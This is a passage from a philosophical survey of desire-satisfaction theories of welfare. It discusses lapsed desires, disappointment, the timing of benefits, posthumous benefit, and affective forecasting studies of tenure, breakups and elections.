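Meyer doubts that Baber's considerations will do much to persuade people who don't already accept a desire theory. His doubt is fair if she means to show that the people in Sumner's cases benefit. Someone who rejects step 4 can accept the earlier steps and still think that Ana's appointment doesn't benefit her.

How much Baber has to show depends on what Sumner meant. If he meant that a desire theory fails by its own standards, because the time gap breaks the link between wanting something and benefiting from it, then it is a good reply to show that the theory is consistent. A theorist who rejects the experience requirement doesn't claim that the benefit lies in how the person feels on getting the thing, so the absence of that feeling is no objection to her theory. If Sumner meant that the theory is false because it counts some things as benefits that aren't,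 Baber has to say more. His counterexample depends on the judgment that the person didn't benefit, which can be questioned, but the fact that the theory implies otherwise isn't a reason to reject it.

She does offer a further reason, which is that people may confuse satisfying a desire with feeling satisfied. When they hear that Dennis got no satisfaction from his job, they may conclude that he got nothing. If they reach their verdict this way, they have made a mistake, and their verdict isn't evidence.

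This explanation works less well for lapsed desires. When people say that it does Ana no good to become a judge at 40, they say it because she no longer wants to be one, not because she feels no satisfaction. The unfelt harms that Baber starts from don't help either, since the husband wants his wife to be faithful while she is having the affair, and the tenant wants privacy throughout the years when her landlord is watching. These cases show that a person can suffer a harm she doesn't feel, but not that she can suffer one she doesn't mind or gain from something she has stopped wanting. A concurrentist can therefore agree with Baber about all of them and still disagree with her about Ana.

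Baber's argument is therefore most useful in the disappointment cases where the desire persists. Mariqueo-Russell gives the example of people who binge-watch an inane television series and go on wanting to watch it even though it leaves them dissatisfied. Since the desire and its object overlap in time, even a simple concurrentist will need something like her defence.

The boat seems to be the best example for her view, since many people will feel that the man has gained something by finishing it. But Heathwood's point that people can confuse welfare with dignity or achievement applies here. Finishing the boat is an achievement and an act of loyalty to a dead father. If the man had simply wanted to own a boat of that colour, just as strongly and for its own sake, getting it would be neither, and the feeling that he had gained something would be much weaker.

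### A benefit with nothing to set against it

Choo describes a case in which other things are equal. At 21, Gary loves Japanese culture and wants to live in Japan, so he joins a Japanese company and hopes for a posting. By his late twenties, he has lost interest completely and, like Ana, is merely indifferent. When he is 30, the company sends him there for two years, and the move frustrates none of his other desires.

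Choo thinks that living in Japan does not in itself make Gary better off, and he cites Sumner, Bykvist, Heathwood and others who judge such cases the same way. Baber's view implies that it does. Homesickness or boredom cannot explain the disagreement, because Gary would be just as content at home.

Suppose that Gary's desire at 21 was so strong that satisfying it would be worth 7. At 30, the company lets him choose between two years in Japan and two years in the same job at home. The canteen at home is slightly better, which is worth 1 to him. Gary knows all the facts, remembers his old enthusiasm well and chooses to stay. On Baber's view, he has passed up something seven times as good for him. It is very hard to accept that a friend who cared only about Gary's welfare ought therefore to urge him to go to Japan, when the friend could give no reason except that Gary used to want to.

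Baber could reply that what is good for someone and what he has reason to choose are different things, as Dorsey says about the pilot and her pill. But the friend isn't choosing anything for himself and is considering only what would be good for Gary. She could also reply that people are still moved by old ambitions. A woman invited to play for her country years after she stopped caring about the sport may go for the sake of her younger self, who practised in the rain every morning. This is true, but it suggests that she now wants to honour that girl's effort, in which case going satisfies a desire she has today, and Gary has no such desire.

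What people say about late success doesn't settle the question. When readers discover a novelist after she has stopped caring about her books, her friends may say that success came too late. They may mean that it did her no good, or only that she couldn't enjoy it. Baber can agree that she couldn't enjoy it and still hold that it benefited her.

None of this refutes Baber, because someone who is confident of the desire theory for other reasons can accept the verdict about Gary, as people accept odd results from theories that otherwise work well. But the verdict is still a weakness, and a desire theorist can avoid it without returning to hedonism by requiring the desire to last. Baber therefore needs a positive reason for counting desires that people no longer have, and the existence of unfelt harms isn't one.

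### Whether the disappointed person got what she wanted

Many desire theorists would deny that Dennis got what he wanted. They can then agree with Sumner that he gained nothing and still hold that satisfying a desire is always a benefit.

In 2011, Lauinger considered and rejected the most sweeping version of this idea, which holds that people never want a job or a relationship as such, only certain good aspects of having it. On this view, Dennis wanted interesting cases and friendly colleagues, and the firm had neither. Lauinger objected that this revises our ordinary idea of desire beyond recognition. Mariqueo-Russell thinks the analysis is right for some cases, including some jobs, as long as it isn't claimed to hold for all of them. It does badly with love, because someone who wants to be with a particular person doesn't just want a list of qualities that anyone might supply, and he can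 still be disappointed after getting what he wanted.

His own proposal is that many of these desires have several parts joined by "and". Dennis wanted to work at the firm *and* to take pleasure in it. He got the first part, so he thinks he got what he wanted, but such a desire is satisfied only if every part comes true. Unlike the analysis that Lauinger rejected, this one allows that Dennis did want that job at that firm. He just wasn't attending to everything his desire contained. Mariqueo-Russell suggests that advertisers encourage this kind of inattention. They show a product alongside comfort, wealth and acceptance, and the customer who wants all of these gets only the product.

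An obvious objection is that anyone who wants two things together must also want each of them. Dennis would then have satisfied a separate desire for the job, and Baber's 5 would apply again. Mariqueo-Russell replies that a person can want tequila with salt without wanting either alone. That is true of tequila, but often not of careers. A woman who wants to publish a novel and have critics admire it will usually be glad to publish it even if they don't. If she also wants publication for its own sake, one of her desires is satisfied and another is frustrated, and we still have to ask whether satisfying the first did her any good.

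Grant and Phillips-Brown reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They reject the common assumption that if someone wants something to be the case, she has a desire that is satisfied whenever it is the case, however it comes about. Their counterexample is Millie, who is eating a cookie and says that she wants some milk, but that the milk in the refrigerator is spoiled, so she doesn't drink it. Intuitively, drinking it wouldn't satisfy her desire, but other philosophers dispute this intuition, so Grant and Phillips-Brown argue from her behaviour. People are disposed to do what they believe will satisfy their desires. If any milk would satisfy Millie's desire, she would be disposed to drink the only milk she has, and she isn't. Yet it is true that she wants milk, and she wouldn't take it back if someone pointed out that she really wants fresh milk. So her desire is satisfied only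 by some ways of drinking milk.

Grant and Phillips-Brown use the case of Trina to answer the objection that Millie does have this disposition but her other desires keep her from acting on it, just as someone who longs for a Porsche may refrain from buying one to avoid ruin. Trina wants a tree in her garden by the end of the day to hide her neighbour's full-size copy of Michelangelo's *David*. The only trees available are bonsais. If someone offered to plant one for her at no cost or trouble, she wouldn't care either way. No other desire is holding her back, so the best explanation of her indifference is that a bonsai isn't a tree of the kind she wants.

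Farokhi Kakesh (2023), in *Desire satisfaction and its discontents*, rejects this and defends the standard view, on which a desire for something is satisfied if and only if that thing comes about. This dispute matters less to the question about welfare than one might expect, because a defender of the standard view can say that Millie wants fresh milk and Dennis wants work he will enjoy. In either case, the answer depends on how much the desire really requires.

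### Whether disappointment becomes impossible

If a theorist may add conditions to a desire after seeing how things turned out, nobody can be disappointed by getting exactly what she wanted, because whenever she finds nothing good in it, the theorist can say that she must have wanted something more. Mariqueo-Russell notes that the standard definition of disappointment already has this result, because it requires a frustrated desire. On that definition, Dead Sea apples can't exist, and anyone who uses it has to explain why they appear to. He doesn't rely on the definition himself, but he thinks that if Dennis had wanted only to get the job, and not to enjoy it, getting it would be unlikely to disappoint him. A careless reader could take this to mean that whenever someone is disappointed, part of what she wanted must be missing.

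In a story that Mariqueo-Russell traces to the villain of the film *Die Hard*, Alexander the Great weeps because he has no more worlds to conquer. Mariqueo-Russell suggests that Alexander wanted to conquer and also wanted there to be more left to conquer, so his desire was frustrated. That may be right, but the only evidence that he wanted more left to conquer is that he wept. If he had wanted some of the world to remain unconquered, we would expect him to have slowed down as he neared the end of it.

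Grant and Phillips-Brown's argument suggests a better method, because it relies on what people are disposed to do *before* they get the thing. Suppose someone had told Dennis, while he was still applying, that he would hate the work. If he would have put his application away and said that he still wanted to work there but not like that, he was in Millie's position, and the job he got was never one that would satisfy him. If he would have sent the application anyway, for the job itself and not the salary, he wanted the job whether or not he enjoyed it. This method doesn't depend on how he felt later, so it allows for someone getting exactly what she wanted and finding nothing good in it.

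The two analyses of Dennis's case also have different practical results. If he didn't get what he wanted, there is no benefit of 5 to offset the unwelcome effects, so the job leaves him 8 worse off instead of 3. Either way, he shouldn't have taken it. But suppose the unwelcome effects come to only 3. If getting the job was a benefit of 5, Dennis is better off by 2 in a job he hates. If it satisfied no desire, he is worse off by 3, and a friend should encourage him to leave.

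The second answer seems right about most real people who hate a job they once wanted, because most of them would have lost interest if they had known. For the few who would have gone ahead, Baber's answer is easier to believe than it first appeared, since they got what they asked for and nobody misled them. *Desire's Own Reasons* argues that whether satisfying a desire would also satisfy the person who has it bears on whether she has reason for the desire. A theorist could accept that and tell such people they would have done well to want something else, while still agreeing with Baber that getting what they did want was worth something to them.

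Looking more closely at what Ana wanted doesn't help resolve the bail reform case. She wanted Parliament to pass the reform whether or not she lived to see the vote, and Parliament passed exactly the law she had in mind.

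## Up to 2025: when a person benefits from a satisfied desire

If the bail reform benefits Ana, it seems there should be a time when it does. But she never wants the reform and has it at the same time, and the same is true of her appointment as a judge if she stopped caring about it at 30. A critic can argue that neither event benefits her, because whatever benefits a person must do so at some time, and no time seems right in either case.

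Desire theorists can't easily dismiss the question, because people talk about welfare at a time, as when they say they had a good week or a miserable childhood. Bradley (2016), in *Well-Being at a Time*, recalls that Ronald Reagan asked Americans in 1980 whether they were better off than four years earlier. Bradley also imagines two societies in which everyone has the same amount of welfare over a lifetime. In one, everyone is equally well off on any given day, while in the other, half are thriving and half are miserable. Describing this difference requires saying how well off people are at particular times.

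Hedonists can easily say when a person benefits, since they think the good times in a life are the pleasant ones. But a person can want something at one time and get it at another, even within an ordinary week. In one of Dorsey's examples, he wants on the morning of 12 January to have a productive rest of the working week, and he does. He asks whether this means that he had a good 12 January or a good week. The question is harder in his example of the man who wanted in 2010 to climb Everest in 2012, but had an aversion to it by the time he had to go. If the climb benefits the man, it could do so in 2010, in 2012, in the two years taken together, or at no particular time.

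### The time of the object and the time of the desire

The obvious answer, which Baber gives, is that a person benefits when the desired thing happens. But this places some benefits at times when the person doesn't exist, and it is awkward even while she is alive. Bradley points out that nobody asked how things were going would say "very well" because she was getting things she used to want and no longer cared about.

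Dorsey thinks this should trouble desire theorists more than anyone. They complain that an objective list theory can award people goods that leave them cold, and the time-of-object view does the same whenever a desire has lapsed. He therefore accepts a principle that Eden Lin later named the synchronic resonance constraint:

*A person does not benefit at a time unless she has the relevant desire at that time.*

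Dorsey's own view is that a person benefits from a satisfied desire at exactly the times when she has the desire, no matter when it is satisfied. A day goes well for her to the extent that the things she wants that day happen at some time or other. The climb therefore makes the man better off in 2010, when he wanted it, and not in 2012. Likewise, Ana's appointment at 40 makes her better off in her twenties, when she wanted it.

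The blog post *Locating the benefit of future-directed desires* (2013) supports this answer by asking for whose sake the appointment would be desirable, rather than when it is good for Ana. The 40-year-old has no interest in it, so if it is desirable for anyone's sake, it is for the 20-year-old's. On this reading, saying when a benefit occurs just means saying which stage of a person receives it. Different stages can then have opposed interests. If Ana at 15 wanted never to be a judge, her appointment is bad for the 15-year-old and good for the 20-year-old, and a theorist has to weigh one against the other.

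Bruckner (2013), in *Present desire satisfaction and past well-being*, defends the same view by gradually widening the gap between desire and object. As Bradley describes the argument, it starts with Lenny, who wants a long kiss and gets one. He is getting what he wants from the moment it starts. If the kiss had been interrupted, he would not have been getting what he wanted even before the interruption, since he wanted a long kiss. So how Lenny fares early on depends on what happens later. In the second case, Olivia wants all day to work all day, and does. She is getting what she wants in the morning, although the afternoon's work is still to come. In the third, Paul wants all day to submit a paper by six o'clock, and does. Bruckner concludes that Paul also benefits in the morning. If a gap of a few hours makes no difference, it is hard to see why a gap of a few decades would.

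Bradley thinks the argument fails at the case of Paul. By mid-morning Olivia has already done some of what she wants to do, whereas Paul hasn't submitted anything. He is going to submit the paper, but that was just as true the week before. One might also resist the argument earlier, since Lenny surely gets *something* he wanted from half a kiss.

The main problem with the time-of-desire view is that it makes people better off before what they want has happened. Bradley asks whether anyone would say that a girl had a wonderful childhood because she wanted to be an astronaut and became one many years later. In a 2009 book he described Kate, a pianist who gives up her evenings in September to practise and plays superbly at the end of the month. We would naturally say that the concert made her efforts worthwhile when it came, not that it had been making the dreary weeks better.

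Dorsey replies that those weeks can still involve a sacrifice. Suppose that in early September Kate wants to go out with a strength of 4 and to play well with a strength of 6. Practising means giving up evenings out, which she would have liked. But on the basic formula, practising gives those weeks a value of 2 (6 − 4), while going out would have given them −2 (4 − 6). If she had wanted to go out more than to play well, practising would have made early September worse on the whole. Dorsey adds that anyone who objects that Kate *felt* no better in early September is relying on the importance of experience, which desire theorists reject. This is a fair answer to an objection about feelings, but Bradley's objection about the astronaut doesn't depend on hedonism, because it is that nothing the girl wanted had happened yet.

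On this view, it also matters how long a desire lasts. Suppose that from the age of 30 a man wants never to get Alzheimer's disease, and that he will lose this desire when he falls ill. In one possible life he falls ill at 50, in another he falls ill at 79, and in both he dies at 80. His frustrated desire lasts 20 years in the first life and 49 in the second, so the second life is worse in that respect. Dorsey answers that people also want an illness to be short, and that this one frustrates many other desires, so the second life need not be worse overall. He accepts that it is worse in that one respect, because he thinks desires matter more when people have held them for longer.

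However, the view handles lapsed desires better than Baber's, which seemed to imply that a good friend should urge Gary to move to Japan long after he had lost interest. Dorsey considers someone who yesterday strongly wanted to play the organ today but now slightly prefers not to. If playing would benefit only his past self, he can decline on the grounds that prudence concerns present and future benefits. To show that this reasoning is legitimate, Dorsey imagines that time travel is possible, and that he could either read a book of knock-knock jokes tomorrow or send it back to himself at 12, when he would have laughed harder. A hedonist who keeps the book can accept that his younger self would have enjoyed it more. Similarly, Gary's friend can accept that moving to Japan would improve Gary's early twenties and still see no reason for him to go.

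One consequence is that the reason to satisfy a desire disappears when the desire does. In Brandt's example of the six-year-old and his roller coaster, Dorsey says that a father who knew his son would be indifferent at fifty, and who could arrange the ride anyway, would make the boy better off by arranging it. (Real fathers can't know this, and should expect the man to want something else.) But if the boy loses interest at seven, all the benefit is then in the past. If only present and future benefits count, the father no longer has any reason to keep the booking, even though the ride would do his son as much good as before.

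### Whichever time comes later

Bradley's objection about Paul's morning reflects a more general principle, which Lin defended in 2017:

*A person does not receive a benefit at a time unless, by then, all the necessary conditions for receiving it have been met.*

Forcehimes (2019), in *Asymmetrism and the Magnitudes of Welfare Benefits*, illustrates the idea with a baby who will one day have a child. The baby is not yet a parent, because a necessary condition of being one is still missing. For a desire theorist, the conditions of benefiting are that the person has had the desire and that what they desired has come about.

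Lin proposed that a person starts to benefit at the time of the desire or the time of its object, whichever is later. Forcehimes describes someone who gave a speech last night and wakes up wanting to have thanked the host. He did thank the host, and on this view he benefits this morning, since he had no such desire last night. If someone wants a journal to accept her paper tomorrow and it does, she benefits tomorrow, even if depression has removed her desire by then. Lin didn't endorse this view over concurrentism. He claimed only that it is the best view for people who think a desire can benefit someone without overlapping in time with its object.

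It is less obvious when such a benefit stops. Suppose that from Monday to Wednesday you want your country to hold the record for most Olympic gold medals, and it holds the record from Tuesday to Friday. Lin says you benefit from Tuesday to Friday, although you have stopped caring by Thursday. If you had wanted it only last month, you would benefit every day your country held the record, and it would be strange if wanting it more recently shortened the benefit.

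Forcehimes asks how much you benefit on each of those days. Suppose the desire has a strength of 12, and the total benefit is also 12, spread evenly. You then gain 3 a day for four days. But if you die on Wednesday night, the 12 is spread over only Tuesday and Wednesday, and you gain 6 on each. Dying would then make those two days better for you, which is hard to believe. The alternative is to count the full strength for each day, so that the total depends on how long the benefit lasts. Forcehimes imagines a five-year-old who reads a book about space and forms a faint desire, with a strength of 1, that we are not alone in the universe. If we are not alone, and she lives to 75, she gains more than 25,000 (1 × 365 × 70). On Lin's view, she gains just as much even if she loses the desire the day after reading the book.

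Forcehimes doesn't raise this objection against Dorsey, on whose view the benefit stops when the desire ends. Lin's view lets people benefit from things they no longer want, so it violates the synchronic resonance constraint. It also needs a separate clause to rule out benefits to the dead, and Bradley doubts that the clause has any real motivation. He describes a man who wants rhinos to exist, stops caring when one scares away his dog, and later dies. Lin's view implies that the man benefits from the existence of rhinos after he stops caring but not after he dies. If the man can benefit without wanting rhinos to exist and without knowing whether they do, it is hard to see why he must be alive to benefit.

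### Both times together

In 2017 Duncan Purves suggested that the person benefits at the two times combined, not at either one alone. Some events occupy interrupted stretches of time, such as a football match with a break between its halves. On this view, Ana benefits at a time made up of her twenties and her years as a judge, though at no moment within it. Purves thinks his view meets both principles, because the desire and its object are both present in the combined time.

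Frederick Choo disagrees in *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being* (2025). If you enjoyed only the first half of a match, it doesn't seem right that you enjoyed yourself at the time made up of both halves. And if Ana has a desire at the combined time because she has it during one part, she should also be indifferent at the combined time because she is indifferent during the other part. She would then both want and not want to be a judge at the same time.

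Purves could avoid the contradiction by saying that Ana wants the post during *part* of the combined time, just as it can be raining in part of England and dry elsewhere. But then the synchronic resonance constraint would exclude little, because any lapsed desire would satisfy it over a stretch of time that included both the desire and the event. The view also seems to give the wrong kind of answer, because someone who wants to know whether Ana had a good year at 40 learns nothing from hearing that she benefited at a longer time that includes that year.

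### Choo's two cases

Choo treats desires about the past differently from lapsed desires about the future, and supports this with two cases. In *Living in Japan*, Gary gets at 30 what he wanted at 21, and Choo thinks he does not benefit at all. In *Singing*, Helen loves karaoke at university and sings well, but doesn't care whether she does. At 50 she takes up singing again, this time seriously. Looking at old photographs, she wants it to be true that she sang well in those days, but she has no idea whether she did. Choo thinks that having sung well benefits her, and that it does so at 50, when she has the desire.

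To rule out the possibility that singing well only had good effects at the time, Choo compares two lives in which the young Helen sings equally well and gains equally from it. In one, the older Helen wants to have sung well, and in the other she doesn't care. He thinks she is better off in the first. Choo reports that some of the people he asked did not share his reactions to both cases. The widow who wants her husband to have died without pain is probably a more persuasive example, because whether he suffered seems to matter much more than whether Helen sang well.

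Together, the two principles lead to the same pair of verdicts. Under the synchronic resonance constraint, Ana can benefit from her appointment only between 20 and 30, while she wants it. Under Lin's principle, she can benefit only from 40 onwards, once she has it. These periods don't overlap, so she never benefits. The widow's husband has already died when she forms her desire, so both conditions are met, and she benefits, for as long as she has the desire. Concurrentists had trouble explaining why the widow's desire should matter and Ana's should not. Choo can explain the difference without requiring either woman to be aware of anything.

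According to Choo, only concurrentism and his own view satisfy both principles:

| View | Desire about the past (Helen) | Lapsed desire about the future (Gary) | No benefit at a time when she lacks the desire | No benefit before all conditions are met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time of the object (Baber) | Benefits when she sang | Benefits at 30 | Violates | Violates |
| Time of the desire (Dorsey, Bruckner) | Benefits at 50 | Benefits at 21 | Satisfies | Violates |
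| Whichever is later (Lin) | Benefits at 50 | Benefits at 30 | Violates | Satisfies |
| Both times together (Purves) | Benefits at the combined time | Benefits at the combined time | Violates, though Purves disagrees | Satisfies |
| Concurrentism (Heathwood) | No benefit | No benefit | Satisfies | Satisfies |
| No benefit from lapsed desires about the future (Choo) | Benefits at 50 | No benefit | Satisfies | Satisfies |

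Lin questions the synchronic resonance constraint by stating a similar one, on which nobody benefits from an event unless she wants it when it happens. Dorsey has to reject this second constraint, since on his view people can benefit from things they wanted only beforehand. Lin suggests that if a desire theorist can reject one constraint, she can reject the other. Choo replies that only the first constraint follows from the idea behind the resonance constraint, since living in Japan already resonated with Gary at 21, even though he was not yet there. Bradley finds both constraints plausible, which leads him to concurrentism.

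Bradley had already described Choo's view in 2016, without adopting it, and had noticed a problem with it. Suppose you are stranded in Antarctica and have lost track of the date. You want the Yankees to win the World Series, and in October they do. On this view, you are benefiting if it is now November but not if it is September. Bradley thinks the month shouldn't make this difference, and he concedes that concurrentism, on which you benefit only in October, has the same problem. He suspects that what matters is whether you are enjoying the thought of a win, in which case no desire theory is right.

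Another worry about Choo's view is that if people benefit from wanting the past to have been as it was, they can do themselves good simply by acquiring such desires. These desires are also the safest to acquire, because nothing can now frustrate them. At sixty, Ana could come to want strongly to have gone to the school she went to. She might well enjoy thinking about it, but it is harder to believe that the match between her new desire and her old school benefits her further. Concurrentists face a version of this problem too, as Faith's pill showed, although Faith had to go on being a pilot to benefit.

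### Desires that depend on their own persistence

Some desire theorists would prefer to say that Gary never got what he wanted, because, as with the wish to swim at moonrise, he wanted it only if he would still want it when the time came. On that reading, every view in the table implies that he did not benefit. Dorsey makes the same point about the boy and the roller coaster, and thinks it explains much of the force of Brandt's example.

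Choo replies with a dilemma. Some desires about the future may not depend on their own persistence. Choo, for example, wants to take care of his wife when he is old, whether or not he will want to then. Dorsey's example is wanting to be teaching philosophy in forty years, regardless of how he will feel about it. If such desires are possible, we can stipulate that Gary's was one of them, and Choo still thinks Gary did not benefit. But if all desires about the future depend on their own persistence, a lapsed desire can never be satisfied, so nobody can benefit from one, as Choo's view implies.

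Choo counts the second possibility as an advantage for his view, but it doesn't seem to be one. Dorsey's and Lin's views are about when a person benefits from a *satisfied* desire. If no lapsed desire is ever satisfied, their views also imply that Gary doesn't benefit, so Gary's case gives no reason to prefer one view to another.

The first possibility is more interesting, because Choo's own example is less clear than Gary's. Suppose that at eighty the husband no longer wants to look after his wife but does so anyway, from habit. Many people would hesitate to say that he gained nothing from becoming the husband he had wanted to be. Part of the reason may be that loyalty is admirable, which isn't the same as being good for the loyal person. But it may also matter that he had considered that he might lose the desire and wanted to look after her all the same. People rarely take this attitude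 to living abroad. To test whether satisfying a lapsed desire can benefit someone, we would need a case where the person had thought about losing the desire and what they wanted was not admirable, and such cases are hard to find.

### Distance in time and distance in space

Dorsey's main argument for counting desires about other times is that desire theorists already count desires about other places. If it doesn't matter that the exile never experiences his children's success, Dorsey asks, why should it matter when the success happens?

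This conflates being far away with being unaware. To separate them, Choo imagines that he is in Singapore, his wife is an astronaut on the moon, and he wants her not to have an affair there. Desire theorists agree that an affair would be bad for him, however far away she is. Choo thinks they should treat distance in time the same way.

Bradley once used a similar argument and has since abandoned it. We speak of how well off people are at a time but not at a place, so it isn't arbitrary to consider only what is happening now when asking how someone is doing now. Choo replies that this confuses the question of when a person benefits with the question of whether she can benefit at all from something at a different time. Answering the first doesn't settle the second, just as we can say that the husband in Singapore is worse off without saying where he is worse off.

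Choo seems right about this, but the comparison with space supports less than Dorsey wants. Distance in space never removes a desire. The astronaut's husband still wants her to be faithful when she has her affair. Over time, Helen and the widow keep their desires about the past, but Gary and the climber no longer want what they once wanted, and the spatial examples include nothing like that. So the argument gives concurrentists a reason to count desires about the past, but little reason to count desires that people have abandoned.

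### Events after death

Ana never abandoned her wish for bail reform, but Choo's view treats it like Gary's wish to live in Japan because both desires end before they are satisfied. The resonance constraint doesn't obviously support this, since Gary at 30 is indifferent to Japan, while Ana, being dead, isn't indifferent to anything. Parfit made a related point about the exile in a passage that Dorsey quotes. If it is bad for the exile that his children's lives go wrong without his ever knowing, Parfit asked, how can it matter whether he is dead when they do, given that his death only ensures that he will never find out?

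It is harder to say who receives the benefit. In 1984 George Pitcher proposed that events after a person's death can harm or benefit the person as they were when alive, not their corpse or ghost. Joel Feinberg adopted this proposal in *Harm to Others* and held that the harm begins when the person acquires the interest that a later event will defeat. On this view, Parliament's vote benefits Ana during the years when she was campaigning for the reform. Dorsey's view has the same implication.

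The vote makes it true that Ana spent her life working for a reform that would succeed. This may sound like changing the past, but the vote doesn't alter anything she thought or felt. Pitcher answered this worry with an example about Ronald Reagan, who was then president. If the world were destroyed during the next presidency, it would be true of Reagan, even while he was in office, that he was the second-to-last president. The world's destruction would make that description true without causing any change in him.

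Bruckner also denies that his view involves backward causation. In one comparison that Choo reports, a shooting is a killing only if the victim dies of the wound, perhaps weeks later. Similarly, if Eve wants in 2025 to be pregnant in 2026, and will be, then it is already true in 2025 that she will be pregnant, and Bruckner holds that her desire is already satisfied. If so, his view meets Lin's principle after all. Choo objects that in 1999 it was also true that Eve would have this desire in 2025. If future truths were enough, her desire would have been satisfied in 1999, long before she had it. He challenges anyone who accepts a future truth in place of the pregnancy, but not in place of the desire, to explain the difference.

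Dorsey can reply that the resonance constraint gives a reason why the desire has to exist when Eve benefits, but not why the thing she wants has to exist then too, since people can care now about what happens later. Choo's other reply is stronger. Most people who want to be pregnant want a pregnancy, not for a statement about next year to be true now, and Eve is not pregnant in 2025.

The real question, then, is whether being well off can depend on later events, as being the last president but one plainly can. Backward causation is not the real difficulty. Bradley argued in 2009 that the value of a time for a person depends only on the good and bad things that happen at that time. Dorsey thinks his own view is compatible even with this principle. On his view, the year 2012 is good for the climber because of something that happens in 2012, but it is good for him *in* 2010, when he wants to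 climb, and Bradley's principle doesn't say when a year has to be good for someone. This is consistent, but it hardly makes it easier to believe that the climber was doing well in 2010 because of a climb that no one had yet made.

Douglas Portmore argued in 2007 that desire theorists should give up posthumous harm. Like Brandt, he thought that counting desires about the future has implausible results, and a theorist who excludes all such desires also excludes those about what happens after death. Choo reaches the same conclusion by elimination, since there is no one to benefit after Ana's death, and what she wanted had not happened before the vote. Even if the dead have a constant welfare of zero, as some philosophers say, nothing raises it. Choo accepts that people should respect wills and a dead person's refusal to donate organs, but he suggests that something other than welfare explains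 why. He mentions Dorsey's proposal that the reasons are like those we have towards our friends.

### Benefits without a date

The elimination is complete only if every benefit has a date. Harry Silverstein, whose chapter on death appeared in the same collection as Baber's reply, thinks it makes no sense to ask when something is good for a person. Ben Bramble also holds that benefits have no dates, and Bykvist suggested something similar in his 2002 reply to Sumner. On this view, the climb, the appointment and the vote can each make a life better without making any part of it better.

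Choo sets this view aside because it conflicts with much of what people say and study. Social scientists measure changes in welfare over time, and someone whose business struggled at first may say that things are going well for her now. This is a serious objection to the claim that *no* benefit has a date, but much less serious if only some benefits lack one. Dorsey describes a position on which benefits have a date when the desire overlaps in time with its object and otherwise have none, but he thinks it leaves too many benefits undated. Choo considers a variant that also dates benefits from desires about the past, and finds it odd that a benefit has no date when the desire and its object both have one.

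But comparisons between dated things often have no date themselves. Suppose a woman is taller at 40 than her mother was at 40. Both heights have dates, but it would be strange to ask in which year the daughter's height at 40 exceeded her mother's. Whether someone got what she wanted likewise depends on a match between her desire and an event, and when these are decades apart, the match may not belong to either decade. If benefiting consists in such a match, it isn't surprising that some benefits have no date. If it instead consists in a condition that the match produces in the person, she should be in that condition at some time, but desire theorists who reject the experience requirement have little reason to believe in such a condition.

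An undated benefit makes it harder to calculate the value of a life. Suppose the dated benefits in Ana's life come to 20 and the vote adds 9. Her life is then worth 29 to her, but adding up how well off she was on each day gives 20. In the extreme case, as Bradley notes, someone could have an excellent life with no good moments in it. He suggests that a desire theorist could avoid this by denying that there is any benefit when the desire and its object don't overlap in time. That may be the more attractive theory, but the extreme case is very unlikely, because nearly everyone also gets many things while still wanting them. *Locating the benefit of future-directed desires* expresses doubt that benefits need dates at all, and Dorsey, in a comment on the post, agrees that one can say they don't.

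So being unable to say when a benefit occurs doesn't show that there was none. The two principles rule out certain times at which a person could benefit, and an undated benefit violates neither. To conclude that Ana gains nothing from the vote, a critic must also assume that every benefit has a date, which someone who believes in posthumous benefit has no reason to accept. This matters a good deal for the bail reform, since the lack of a suitable time was one of the main objections to counting it as a benefit. It matters much less for Gary, since people who doubt that living in Japan did him any good doubt it because he had stopped wanting to go.

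## Wishes carried out later: forecasting studies, advance directives and public policy

Philosophers design cases like Ana's and Gary's to isolate one factor at a time, so the cases don't show how often people get what they wanted and find nothing good in it. Psychologists have some evidence from studies of affective forecasts, which are people's predictions of how an event will make them feel. The studies compare these predictions with what people report after such events.

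### Predicted and reported happiness

Tenure, a permanent university post, is a good stand-in for Ana's seat on the bench, because assistant professors usually work towards it for years. Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998), in *Immune Neglect*, wrote to 97 assistant professors at the University of Texas at Austin and to 123 former ones whom the university had considered for tenure since 1984. They received complete answers from 33 current assistant professors, 47 people who had got tenure and 20 whom the university had turned down. The current assistant professors predicted their general happiness, on a scale from 1 to 7, at various times after getting or being denied tenure. The former ones rated how happy they were now.

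| | Average prediction | Average report |
|---|---|---|
| Got tenure, first five years | 5.90 | 5.24 |
| Denied tenure, first five years | 3.42 | 4.71 |
| Got tenure, years six to ten | 5.65 | 5.82 |
| Denied tenure, years six to ten | 4.97 | 5.23 |

The assistant professors expected the tenure decision to make a difference of about 2.5 points in the first five years (5.90 − 3.42). Among people who had been through it, the difference was about 0.5 (5.24 − 4.71) and not statistically significant. But only seven people in the sample had been denied tenure within the previous five years. The predictions and reports also came from different people, and Gilbert and colleagues point out that those who most dreaded a refusal may have worked hardest to avoid one.

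They found much the same pattern when they asked students about romantic relationships. Students who had never been through a breakup predicted, on average, that their happiness would be 3.89 two months after one, but students whose relationships had ended within the past two months averaged 5.42. Predictions about being in a relationship were much more accurate. Single students predicted an average of 5.79 six months into a relationship, and students who were in one averaged 5.91 if it was new and 5.71 if it had lasted longer than six months.

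Gilbert and colleagues had the same people both predict and report their happiness. They interviewed 57 voters leaving a polling station during the 1994 election for governor of Texas, and reached 25 of them by telephone a month later. Supporters of the losing candidate, Ann Richards, had expected their happiness to be 4.07 if she lost, but reported 5.33. Supporters of the winner, George Bush, were about as happy as they had expected.

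Across the three studies, people substantially overestimated the effect of bad events (a correlation of about 0.4) but hardly overestimated that of good events (between 0.02 and 0.12). Gilbert and colleagues suggest that people have a "psychological immune system", a set of habits such as rationalising and finding excuses, which repairs their mood after a setback, and that nothing similar lowers it after a success. The system works best unnoticed, so people leave it out of their predictions.

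These results give little support to the idea that Dead Sea apples are common, since people predicted their reactions to good events fairly well. The recently tenured professors do seem to have been somewhat less happy than their junior colleagues expected to be after getting tenure, which fits Sidgwick's more ordinary case of something that only partly meets expectations.

An average can also hide a few severe disappointments. Suppose that 21 of the 25 recently tenured professors were exactly as happy as forecast, at 5.90, and the other four were very unhappy, at 2. The average would be about 5.28, close to the 5.24 that Gilbert and colleagues found. We can't tell from their figures whether a few professors were severely disappointed or all of them were slightly let down.

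### Happy in general, or happy about the event

Gilbert and colleagues asked people how happy they were in general. A professor may be delighted with her post whenever she thinks of it and still be no happier on an ordinary day, because she is thinking about her bad knee. She isn't disappointed in the sense that matters to Sumner's objection, since she finds plenty to like about the post.

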